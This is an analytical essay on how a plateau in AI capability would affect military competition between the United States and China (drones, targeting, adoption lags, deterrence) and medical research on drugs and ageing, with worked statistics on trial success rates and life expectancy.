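If a plain drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. With the module, the drone costs $800 but hits 75% of the time, so each hit costs under $1,100. The army also needs only a fifth as many drones and flights for the same number of hits. The real saving is probably smaller, because the study found that the strikes were still imprecise and a drone that reaches a vehicle doesn't always destroy it.

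This improvement required no progress in frontier models. According to Steckler, the image-recognition models that drones usually carry have more or less stopped improving on standard tests, yet armies are still finding uses for them. Frontier models are too large and slow to run on a small drone. If AI research stalled, engineers could keep improving drones for years with more efficient chips and smaller versions of existing models.

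Humans still do most of the work of operating unmanned systems in Ukraine. Each system needs at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, the company that makes the $300 module, called the state of drone swarming "overstated". Some units have dealt with jamming without AI, by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable.

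American forces have used more advanced AI for targeting. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, first relied on image recognition, which raised the number of targets staff could process each day from under 100 to 1,000. After Maven added Anthropic's Claude, the figure rose to 5,000, according to an official Steckler cites. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

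That is about 340 a day, or 7% of what the system could reportedly process. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since staff may reject many listed targets. But they suggest the limit had moved from finding targets to having enough aircraft, munitions and worthwhile things to hit. More capable AI would not have raised that limit much.

Steckler judges that the strikes did not bring strategic success either, and he compares the number of targets to the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam. Fast targeting can kill civilians when a target is wrong. American investigators were looking into a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers, though Steckler doesn't claim that AI selected the target.

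### What slows adoption in the American military

In a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examines why the US military adopts AI slowly. He uses autonomous drones as his test case and draws on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, defence companies and universities. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups and considers which would remain in a total war with an equally strong enemy.

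| Barrier | An example from the study | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent would help with some |
| Cultural inertia | For a decade the Army treated its Shadow drone as an accessory for helicopter pilots | Would fade after early setbacks |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one drone, the Switchblade | Would speed up |
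| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing surveillance drone | Would mostly disappear |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | The hardest would remain |
| Testing and evaluation | A robot helicopter flew about a year after the contract but needed six more years to be cleared for operations | Would speed up, down to a minimum standard |
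| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update in 2024 because he was unsure about using it in combat | Would remain difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Would loosen, but not vanish |

The Pentagon's Replicator programme ran into several of these problems at once. It set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. Ukraine, which uses about 9,000 drones a day, would use that many in under three hours. Most of Replicator's drones were Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Horowitz, who helped start the programme, says redirecting 0.05% of the defence budget took more than 40 briefings to Congress.

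The study is a practitioner's argument. Steckler does not say how many people he interviewed, and he can't show how much delay each barrier causes. He acknowledges that drones are among the hardest cases, because they have to be built in huge numbers and flown in bad weather under attack. Software can spread much faster. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of a program that links the military's command centres, which had a basic working version after 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. The contrast with Replicator is striking, although Plumb used to run the Pentagon office responsible for the program, so she is not a neutral judge.

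A plateau would remove one cause of delay in the military's adoption of AI. Steckler writes that the Pentagon's procurement system can produce elaborate weapons over 20 years but can't keep up with a technology that changes in weeks. If AI stopped changing, the officials who write requirements, test equipment and train soldiers could catch up with it, which would help slow organisations more than fast ones.

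### Scharre's case that the contest is over adoption

Scharre disputes that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. Academics use "arms race" for two countries that drive each other to spend unusually large amounts on weapons. On an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in October 2025, he said that the Pentagon didn't know how much it was spending on AI, and that Bloomberg had estimated from the budget that it was about 1%. He said this showed AI was "not even a priority" for the Pentagon, whatever senior officials claim.

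The estimate was already a couple of years old when Scharre cited it. One percent of the roughly $1 trillion that Congress appropriated for defence in 2026 would be $10 billion, about a seventieth of what the four largest American technology companies planned to invest that year. The military can buy what those companies build, so the figure is poor evidence of how much AI matters to the armed forces. It better supports Scharre's point that they were putting little effort into using AI.

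His main argument compares two delays:

years behind the frontier = research lag + adoption lag

Scharre estimates that China's best AI laboratories are at most 6 to 12 months behind America's, and that the US military is 5 to 10 years behind the frontier in adopting AI. If the US military's lag is five years, Chinese forces would field more advanced AI than American ones as long as their own adoption lag was under four years. Scharre thinks nobody knows which military is better at adopting AI.

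Scharre's range of five to ten years looks too high for some software, because American forces were using Claude for targeting within months of the interview. It is more believable for weapons and for reorganising whole units. If frontier AI stopped improving at the end of 2026 and his range was right, American forces would not make full use of AI at that level until between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036.

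If AI stopped improving, the research lag would disappear once the side that was behind caught up. The adoption lag would disappear more slowly. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to assimilate AI is like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Once both lags were gone, the two sides would have equally capable AI, and any lasting advantage would have to come from the number of weapons, the skill of the people using them, and the data and tactics built around the models.

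### Submarines and faster science

The strongest argument against Scharre's view is that AI could change the science behind weapons, not just the way armies use them. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about detecting submarines. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all keep nuclear missiles on submarines, because an enemy that cannot find the submarines cannot destroy them in a first strike. The paper supposes that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting them ten times faster.

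In that case, the decade to 2040 would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate, so navies in 2040 would face the sensors that planners had expected in 2130. America's 12 new Columbia-class submarines are due to serve until late this century, and the paper puts the end of their service at about 2080. It calculates that before the last of them is first deployed, sensing would be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected for 2080.

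The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI makes research ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, that would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work, and at exactly 90% it would have to do its share instantly. Building sensors and testing them at sea will take far more than a tenth of the time for years to come. The table applies several speed-ups to the paper's example, including the 1.8-fold one calculated earlier for AI that does half the work.

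| Speed of research from 2030 | Sensors available in 2040 are those once expected in | Sensors once expected in 2080 arrive in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2130 | 2035 |
| 3 times | 2060 | 2047 |
| 1.8 times | 2048 | 2058 |
| 1.2 times | 2042 | 2072 |

AI that has stopped improving would probably belong in one of the bottom two rows. Navies would then have decades to respond instead of a few years, though the submarines could still face the sensors of 2080 about 20 years early. The example leaves out that research on hiding submarines would speed up too.

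Physics also limits what better sensors can do. One way to find a submarine is to detect the small disturbance that its steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. That disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive would detect the same submarine only 10 times as far away, even if there were no natural magnetic noise. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive but need intense cooling. AI has shown some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but no one has confirmed a breakthrough. Underwater drones that hunt submarines also can't easily coordinate, because radio waves hardly travel through water.

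Existing AI can help pick a submarine's faint signal out of the noise and combine readings from different kinds of sensors. Researchers have long worked on both, and neither needs AGI, so this work could continue even if AI stopped improving.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that narrow AI has already disrupted the pace of science. They calculate that at the pre-AI rate of progress, scientists could not have predicted protein structures as well as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. They also cite nearly 400,000 new stable materials that AI identified, which would have taken more than a century to find at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. These systems were far less general than today's language models, so a plateau in general ability would not prevent more such advances. But turning a predicted material into a working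 sensor or stealth coating takes much more work. The three authors also concede that AI has not led to any known breakthrough capable of undermining American military superiority, though a country that had made one would try to keep it secret.

Another argument in the same paper holds up better if AI stops improving. A small team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars for one promising new idea about breaking codes. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, which would be worthwhile even if each idea had a tiny chance of success. This works where a computer can check the answer cheaply. The paper includes finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among such problems. That seems right for software that analyses existing recordings, but not for a new sensor that has to be tested at sea.

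### The balance between the United States and China

In the UK government's Slow Burn scenario, China becomes more competitive with the United States, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. The Chinese strengths behind this shift, large-scale deployment and manufacturing, could also matter in war, as drones show.

Chinese companies make more than 80% of the world's commercial drones and 90% of those sold in the United States, according to Steckler. China is also on course to dominate the market for the older, simpler chips that control a drone's flight and communications. American law restricts the use of Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" as a result. Higher American wages also add to the cost. A worker at one Ukrainian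 drone maker earns about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of the pay for comparable American work.

Production matters more as a war goes on. Finding targets well achieves little if an army runs out of munitions, and Weisiger expects any weapon that gives one side an advantage to become the other side's main target. An army that used AI well would therefore need a constant supply of replacement weapons. If neither side could expect a better AI model next year, making more weapons would be one of the few reliable ways to get ahead.

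Electricity would also matter, both for factories and for running large numbers of AI agents, so America's trouble building data centres could weaken it militarily. The Pentagon asked Congress for $4.2 billion to build its own AI infrastructure, but by August 2026 Congress had not approved the money.

China's advantage is less clear in combat experience. Armies need data from real battlefields because enemies use decoys, smoke and other tricks that never appear in ordinary training data. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The self-driving car company Waymo can train on more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, but no military has similar data for the places where it might fight. Ukraine and Russia have the most relevant data. China has not fought a major war since 1979. The American services have plenty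 of data but use it badly. An Army project manager said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and the Navy keeps only a tiny fraction of what its warships record.

Allies could also make up for some of the United States' industrial weakness. In the first round of a Pentagon competition for cheap drones, a Ukrainian company working with a British partner scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entrant. American firms can move quickly too. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Nobody yet knows whether the company could produce the drone in very large numbers.

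Software would still affect military power after the underlying models stopped improving. Horowitz describes a drone as a truck, a brain and a payload, and thinks the war in Ukraine shows the brain sometimes matters much more than the truck. A country with better programmers could get more from the same model, and it could update every drone it already owned.

Export controls on advanced chips would still have some effect, because a military needs chips to run AI as well as to train it. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output a country can produce continuously, and how quickly it could redirect its computers to military work in an emergency. On both measures, the side with more chips would have an advantage even if its rival had identical models. Plumb and Horowitz warned in 2025 that looser controls were helping China adopt AI faster. But countries can evade the controls.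 Russia, for example, has obtained Nvidia processors for its drones on the grey market. Running a fixed model would also get cheaper each year, so a country could do more with a limited supply of chips.

On balance, a plateau would probably help China in a long war decided by production, unless America and its allies used the time to build their own supply of parts. The effect on a conflict over Taiwan is less clear. Existing AI can recognise ships in open water far more easily than fighters in a crowded city, which would help Taiwan's defenders against an invasion fleet. Ukraine has sunk or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions in total. But Taiwan's defenders would need large stocks before the war began, because China could make the island very hard to resupply.

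### Sabotage and deterrence

Fear of being left behind could lead a country to attack a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any project that threatened to give one country dominance, or that its makers might lose control of. A simplified version of the choice facing the weaker side is:

attack only if p × D > W

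Here p is the chance that the rival's project will give it a decisive advantage, D is the harm that would result, and W is the expected harm from attacking, including retaliation. If D were ten times W, the weaker side would attack only if it put p above 10%. Pruet and colleagues likewise argue that a country that expects AI to improve gradually has time to respond and little reason to strike, whereas one that expects a sudden leap has much more reason to.

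A technical ceiling would bring p close to zero as long as people believed the ceiling was real. Horowitz thinks a surprise attack over AGI is very unlikely even without a plateau. The attacker would have to believe that the race ended at AGI, that coming second was worthless, and that it knew exactly what to hit and when. A leader with even slight doubts would probably rather try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power.

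A plateau reached by agreement would be less reassuring, because a country could secretly break the agreement and pull ahead. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can barely observe. If it could, each side might suspect the other of cheating and again have a motive for sabotage. Spying and theft would continue in any case.

The risk of accidental escalation depends much less on how intelligent AI becomes. Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other too fast for people to intervene. Trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes in this way. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too sharply, but armies at war have no equivalent safeguard. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how America should respond if its competitors' machines made faster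 but worse decisions. If AI stops improving, competitors could have machines like these, fast enough to put pressure on human commanders but not reliable enough to replace them.

Scharre expects the shift to machine-speed war to take decades, though parts of it happened long ago. American warships have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s, and in 2003 the Patriot air defence system was involved in several incidents of friendly fire by American forces. A plateau would allow years of further testing, and governments could use the time to agree on limits, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

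Another decade of testing the same models would help least with warnings of a nuclear attack. In 1983 a Soviet computer reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and treated it as a false alarm. Scharre doubts that anyone could train an AI system to make such a judgement reliably, or verify that it could, because there are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to learn from.

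## Medical research and the effort to slow ageing

Many people who want superintelligence want it mainly because they hope it would cure most diseases and stop ageing. How much a plateau in AI progress would matter to them depends on what limits medicine now. If biology lacks brilliant ideas, patients would have to wait until AI improved again, but if it lacks evidence about human bodies, better AI would have helped less than people hoped.

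### What medicine needs from AI

The best-known optimistic forecast is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that can direct laboratory work as well as analyse data.

Amodei argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new ways to measure or alter living cells. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. He infers that a lack of talent limits such discoveries more than slow experiments do, so AI could make them ten times as often. He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress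 into one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

He applies the same reasoning to the length of life. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another century's worth of progress might double it again to 150, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is even more confident. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts human-level AI by 2029 and "longevity escape velocity" soon afterwards, when each year of research adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy. He also expects tiny robots to repair the body from inside.

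If Amodei and Kurzweil are right, a plateau would be a medical disaster, because medicine would make ten years of progress in a decade instead of as much as a hundred. However, the AI "geniuses" Amodei describes fall somewhat short of superintelligence as usually defined, so a plateau that began late enough could still bring most of the progress he hopes for. The systems of late 2026 are well below his standard because they are worst at the kind of original thinking that CRISPR required.

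Others think specialised AI like today's could achieve a great deal. Alex Zhavoronkov runs Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to discover drugs. He has 30 projects aimed at proteins that may be involved in both a disease and ageing, so that a company could win approval for treating the disease and then study the drug's effect on ageing. He expects many dramatic miracles within twenty years, but not several within ten (Oreskovic, 2025, *Longevity science is on the cusp of major breakthroughs thanks to AI*). He has a commercial interest in this approach, and his forecast presumably allows for better AI, but his projects use existing tools.

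In Mindplex's *Solving aging* (2024), the futurist David Wood argues that people could end ageing with AI only modestly more capable than the best of that year. He sees ageing as damage that the body gradually stops repairing. Engineers might fix this damage without understanding all of human metabolism, for example by clearing out worn-out cells or adding new stem cells. They would have to test repairs in animals to learn which ones work well together. Wood helps lead a foundation that runs such experiments on mice, and he complains that AI start-ups are taking money that this work needs. On his view, a plateau in AI might even help if investors who gave up on AI put their money into biology.

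A third group thinks that research using any kind of AI would soon have to wait for evidence from human trials. Teslo's 2026 essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes a drug's chance of success from the time needed to test it in people. Better AI may raise the chance of success, but researchers still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and see what happens.

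Language models also had advantages that medical AI lacks. They learned from billions of examples of human writing, and people can often judge an answer within seconds. Nobody has a comparable record of the molecules in human bodies, privacy laws make it hard to collect one, and a drug's side effects may take decades to appear. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, AI's greatest success in biology, learned from a public databank of protein structures that scientists had been filling since 1971. If trials and data are the main obstacle, a plateau would slow medicine relatively little, but patients would wait a long time for major advances either way.

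### From an idea to an approved drug

A new drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from research to approval, according to an OpenAI paper, and the human trials alone take a median of 8.3 years. AI can help at every step, but it has changed the early stages most.

| Stage | What developers need to find out | Main use of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Which protein or process in the body to alter | Searching genetic and cell data for candidates |
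| Designing a molecule | What will act on the target and behave well in the body | Proposing molecules and ranking them |
| Tests in cells and animals | Whether the drug is safe enough to give to people | Predicting some harmful effects in advance |
| Phase 1, with 20 to 100 people | What dose is safe | Helping to plan the trial |
| Phase 2, with up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work | Matching patients to the trial |
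| Phase 3, usually with 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than the alternative | Choosing hospitals and handling data |
| Regulatory review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | Drafting documents |

AI has shortened the early stages of drug development. Insilico took 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to having a molecule ready for safety tests, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. That saves roughly two of the 12 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. Even if AI eliminated all the time before the first human trial, a typical drug would still need more than eight years.

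The industry as a whole hasn't sped up so far. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because companies struggled to enrol patients, and the gaps between trials grew.

### Why better molecules help only so much

Most drugs that enter human trials fail. According to *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, about 52% get through phase 1 and 28.9% of the survivors get through phase 2. Teslo puts the average for phase 3 at 57.8%. Regulators approve around 90.6% of the drugs that companies then submit. A drug has to pass every stage, so the rates multiply:

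0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079, or 7.9%

Other estimates run up to about 12%, depending on the drugs and years counted. If AI designed molecules so well that 85% passed phase 1, the overall success rate would rise only to 12.9%, because a safe, well-designed molecule still fails if it acts on the wrong part of the disease.

| Assumption | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Overall success | Drugs entering trials per approval |
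|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rates | 52% | 28.9% | 7.9% | 12.7 |
| Better molecules | 85% | 28.9% | 12.9% | 7.8 |
| Every molecule passes phase 1 | 100% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 6.6 |
| Better understanding of disease | 52% | 50% | 13.6% | 7.3 |
| Better molecules and better understanding | 85% | 50% | 22.3% | 4.5 |

Raising the phase 1 success rate also saves less money than the table suggests. Developers need about 6.6 phase 2 trials per approval in each of the first three rows, so they save only on phase 1 trials, which are the smallest. If they understood diseases well enough to get half of their drugs through phase 2, they would need only 3.8 phase 2 trials per approval.

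AI can improve drug molecules more easily than it can improve the choice of target. Chemists know many of the rules that decide whether a molecule will dissolve, reach its target and leave the body safely, and they have plenty of data for training models. But for many diseases, nobody knows what goes wrong first. ProMarket concludes that AI has largely solved the problem of bad molecules but has done little about wrong guesses about the biology. That fits the clinical results so far, though "largely solved" is a little strong.

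### How drugs discovered with AI have done

By November 2026 no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, reports that about 70% of patients in its main phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The FDA is due to decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027.

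In another phase 3 trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for an approved rival, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. This is strong evidence for computer-aided design. But both pills act on the same protein, so the designers started with a target that another drug had already shown to work. People also dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its inventors combined machine learning with older physics-based simulations.

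Insilico's rentosertib is a better test of AI's ability to find new biology, since AI picked the target as well as the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that stiffens the lungs and usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The phase 2a trial, in China, randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day.

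The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that after 12 weeks, this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on 60 mg and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in those on the placebo. Each group had only about 18 people, so the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group, and runs from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml for the placebo group. The quality-of-life data were inconclusive.

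The result justified a larger trial but did not show that the drug works. PharmaVoice reported in July 2026 that rentosertib was moving into a 52-week phase 3 trial in China. Other companies have had setbacks. In 2025, Recursion dropped its leading drug, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after early signs of benefit faded. Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS didn't get past phase 1. Recursion has since had a more encouraging result with another drug, which reduced precancerous growths by a median of 43% over three months in patients with an inherited bowel condition.

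In the most widely cited count of such drugs, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2, as *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports. Because the phase 2 count includes only ten drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the count can't show whether AI beats the industry average of 29%. A newer estimate in PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* puts the phase 2 rate at 45%, also based on limited data.

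Roland makes a fairer comparison, between small companies that use AI and other small companies. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI group's drugs passed phase 1, a substantially higher share than in the other group, but the two groups did about equally well in phase 2. Too few drugs had finished phase 3 to compare the groups there.

Even the phase 1 advantage may not be entirely due to better design. Bender and colleagues, whose objection appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI projects target familiar diseases with familiar types of molecule, which are less likely to cause unexpected harm. On this evidence, AI probably designs safer molecules than chemists used to, but nobody has yet shown that it is much better at predicting which treatments will work.

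### Whether better drugs would make trials faster

Amodei answers the argument that clinical trials will hold AI back. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug lengthens life by a few months, and researchers need huge studies to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. When COVID vaccines turned out to work very well, regulators approved them within nine months.

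The statistics partly support him. Suppose a trial divides people equally between a drug and a placebo and counts deaths. For an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual level of significance, the number of deaths it needs is roughly:

deaths needed = 31.4 / (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate among people taking the drug divided by the rate among those taking the placebo. A trial needs about 630 deaths to detect the effect of a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth (h = 0.8), but only 65 for one that halves it. In a trial of 3,000 people whose death rate starts at 2% a year, this would take around nine years for the first drug and about a year and a half for the second.

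Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is Teslo's best counterexample to the idea that confidence in a drug makes trials easy. Researchers have an unusually reliable animal model of the disease, and 83.7% of its phase 3 trials succeed, yet companies have only two new candidates in late-stage trials. Broken bones are fairly rare even among people at high risk, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

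Companies prefer to study diseases for which they can find out sooner whether a drug works. One study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Regulators approve most blood cancer drugs using surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements, such as a blood marker, used in place of slow outcomes such as death. The study estimated that getting a drug to market a year earlier would raise investment by 7% to 23%.

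AI companies also hope to predict results by simulating trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that a start-up called BioinvestGPT forecast six major trials before the results came out and got five right. That is promising, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well 11% of the time. The forecast it got wrong was for pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol carrier in the blood that doctors associate with heart disease. The simulation predicted success, but in September 2026 Novartis announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes.

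Regulation causes some of the delays in medical research. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them, without a second scientific review by the national regulator. Teslo reports that industry leaders think trials there can start giving people drugs about twice as fast as in the United States. Other governments could adopt the same rule just as easily during a plateau in AI progress.

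### How much life a treatment could add

Among adults, the chance of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years of age. Demographers call this pattern Gompertz's law, after the British actuary who described it in 1825. As a formula:

death rate at age x = A × 2^(x/8)

Here A is a constant that sets the overall level. Halving the death rate at every age would give each person the rate that people eight years younger have now, so a 70-year-old would face the risks of a 62-year-old. People would die only about eight years later on average, because their risk would still double every eight years.

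The gain is smaller for anyone who starts treatment late. The table uses the formula with a constant that makes 87 the most common age at death, which fits rich countries reasonably well.

| Effect of the treatment | Extra years if it starts at 30 | At 65 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts death rates by a fifth | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Halves death rates | 7.8 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Halves the speed of ageing, so that risk doubles every 16 years | 35 | 8.6 | 2.9 |

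Cancer causes roughly a fifth of deaths in the United States, so even a complete cure would add only two or three years to average life expectancy. People who escaped cancer would soon face rising risks from heart disease, dementia and infections.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Amodei's hope of reaching 150. Much of the rise in life expectancy from 40 to 75 came from saving infants and children, each of whom gained decades. Rich countries can't repeat that gain, because few children die there now. Going from 75 to 150 by lowering death rates alone would mean cutting them at every age to about 1/660 of their present level, or more than nine successive halvings. Reaching 150 would almost certainly require slowing ageing or repeatedly repairing its damage.

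### Why ageing is so hard to test

A drug that slowed ageing would do little at first. Suppose a drug halved the speed of ageing in 65-year-olds, which would be a major medical advance. At the start of a trial, people taking it would have the same risk of death as the control group. After five years their risk would be about 19% lower, but over the whole five years they would have had only about 11% fewer deaths. By the earlier formula, a five-year trial would need more than 20,000 people to detect the difference reliably. Amodei's point about powerful drugs therefore applies much better to treatments that immediately repair old bodies than to those that slow further decline.

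Companies also face a legal obstacle, because the FDA approves drugs for particular diseases or conditions and does not treat ageing as one of them. Researchers led by Nir Barzilai, of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, designed a trial called Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) to get round this. Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug that some studies have linked to longer life. The researchers plan to give it or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes and follow them for about six years. They would measure how long people go before they die or first develop any of several age-related diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia.

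These events are much more common than deaths alone, so a trial of this size can detect a smaller effect. Barzilai's team met FDA officials in 2015 and came away believing the agency would accept the design. But metformin has been off patent for decades, so no company stands to earn much from a positive result, and ten years later the researchers had still not raised all of the tens of millions of dollars they needed. The four largest American technology firms plan to spend about that much on AI and other investment every hour in 2026.

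A reliable surrogate endpoint would make ageing trials much shorter. The leading candidates are ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from measurements of the body. Most use methylation, a chemical marking on DNA that changes over a lifetime. The geneticist Steve Horvath published the best-known early clock in 2013. It used 353 sites on the genome to estimate people's age, with a median error of under four years. Later clocks instead predict a person's risk of death or how fast they are ageing.

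An ageing clock can predict who will die soon without being a good way to test a drug. Grey hair also predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. Pelacarsen's failure shows that a promising marker can mislead. To use a clock as a surrogate endpoint, researchers would have to show that a treatment's effect on the clock predicts its effect on how long people live. That would require several treatments known to lengthen human life, and researchers don't yet have any that do so by slowing ageing.

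Clocks can also disagree. In CALERIE, a trial in the United States, 220 adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years. Those who cut calories aged 2% to 3% more slowly by one clock, but two other clocks showed no change. Nobody can say which was right without waiting decades.

The goal is to extend "healthspan", the healthy part of life, but Sherry Zhang of the Buck Institute, a centre for research on ageing in California, says in The Scientist's *The Translatability Gap* that everyone her institute speaks to defines the term differently. Her colleague Nathan Price says AI is rapidly improving scientists' ability to search the literature, but their ability to run safety trials isn't keeping up.

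AI can help find better surrogate endpoints, but the bone disease example suggests this will be slow. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Teslo attributes most of the delay to data scattered among companies, weak incentives to pay for something that every competitor could use, and an unclear approval process, none of which would need better AI to fix.

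Regulators are moving cautiously. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on using AI to produce evidence about drugs, with a seven-step method for judging whether a model is credible for a given purpose. That December, according to Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026), it qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) proposes that the FDA accept validated models or smaller studies whenever they can settle a particular question, and require randomised human trials only when nothing else can. This could speed up many decisions, but it would help least with drugs against ageing, because researchers can't validate a model of effects that take 30 years to appear until they have observed those effects. During a plateau, regulators would at least have time to validate one set of models thoroughly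 before developers replaced it.

### Reprogramming old cells

The most ambitious approach now reaching patients is an attempt to make old cells young. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four proteins can turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialised identity, which would be disastrous in a working heart or liver, and it can form tumours. In partial reprogramming, researchers switch the proteins on only briefly, or use only some of them, hoping the cell will lose signs of age but keep its identity.

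In mice, three of the four proteins restored some lost vision after damage to the optic nerve. In January 2026 the FDA allowed Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to begin the first human trial of this method. Doctors inject a virus carrying the genes for these three proteins into the eye of a patient with glaucoma or another optic nerve disease, and the patient takes an antibiotic that switches the genes on. The trial mainly tests safety. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and largely closed off from the rest of the body, but success there would not show that doctors could safely rejuvenate a whole person.

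In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive, announced that a small language model trained for protein design had produced improved versions of two of Yamanaka's proteins. In laboratory dishes, markers of reprogramming appeared at more than 50 times the level seen with the natural proteins. More than 30% of the model's suggested versions of one protein outperformed the original, compared with a typical rate of under 10% for conventional methods.

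This was a good use of AI because researchers could test many designs in days and count the cells that responded. It also supports Zhavoronkov's and Wood's position, since the model came from an older generation and specialised in one job. But the markers only show how well cells turn into stem cells, not whether people live longer. A more powerful protein may also be more dangerous, and the two companies stand to gain from the result.

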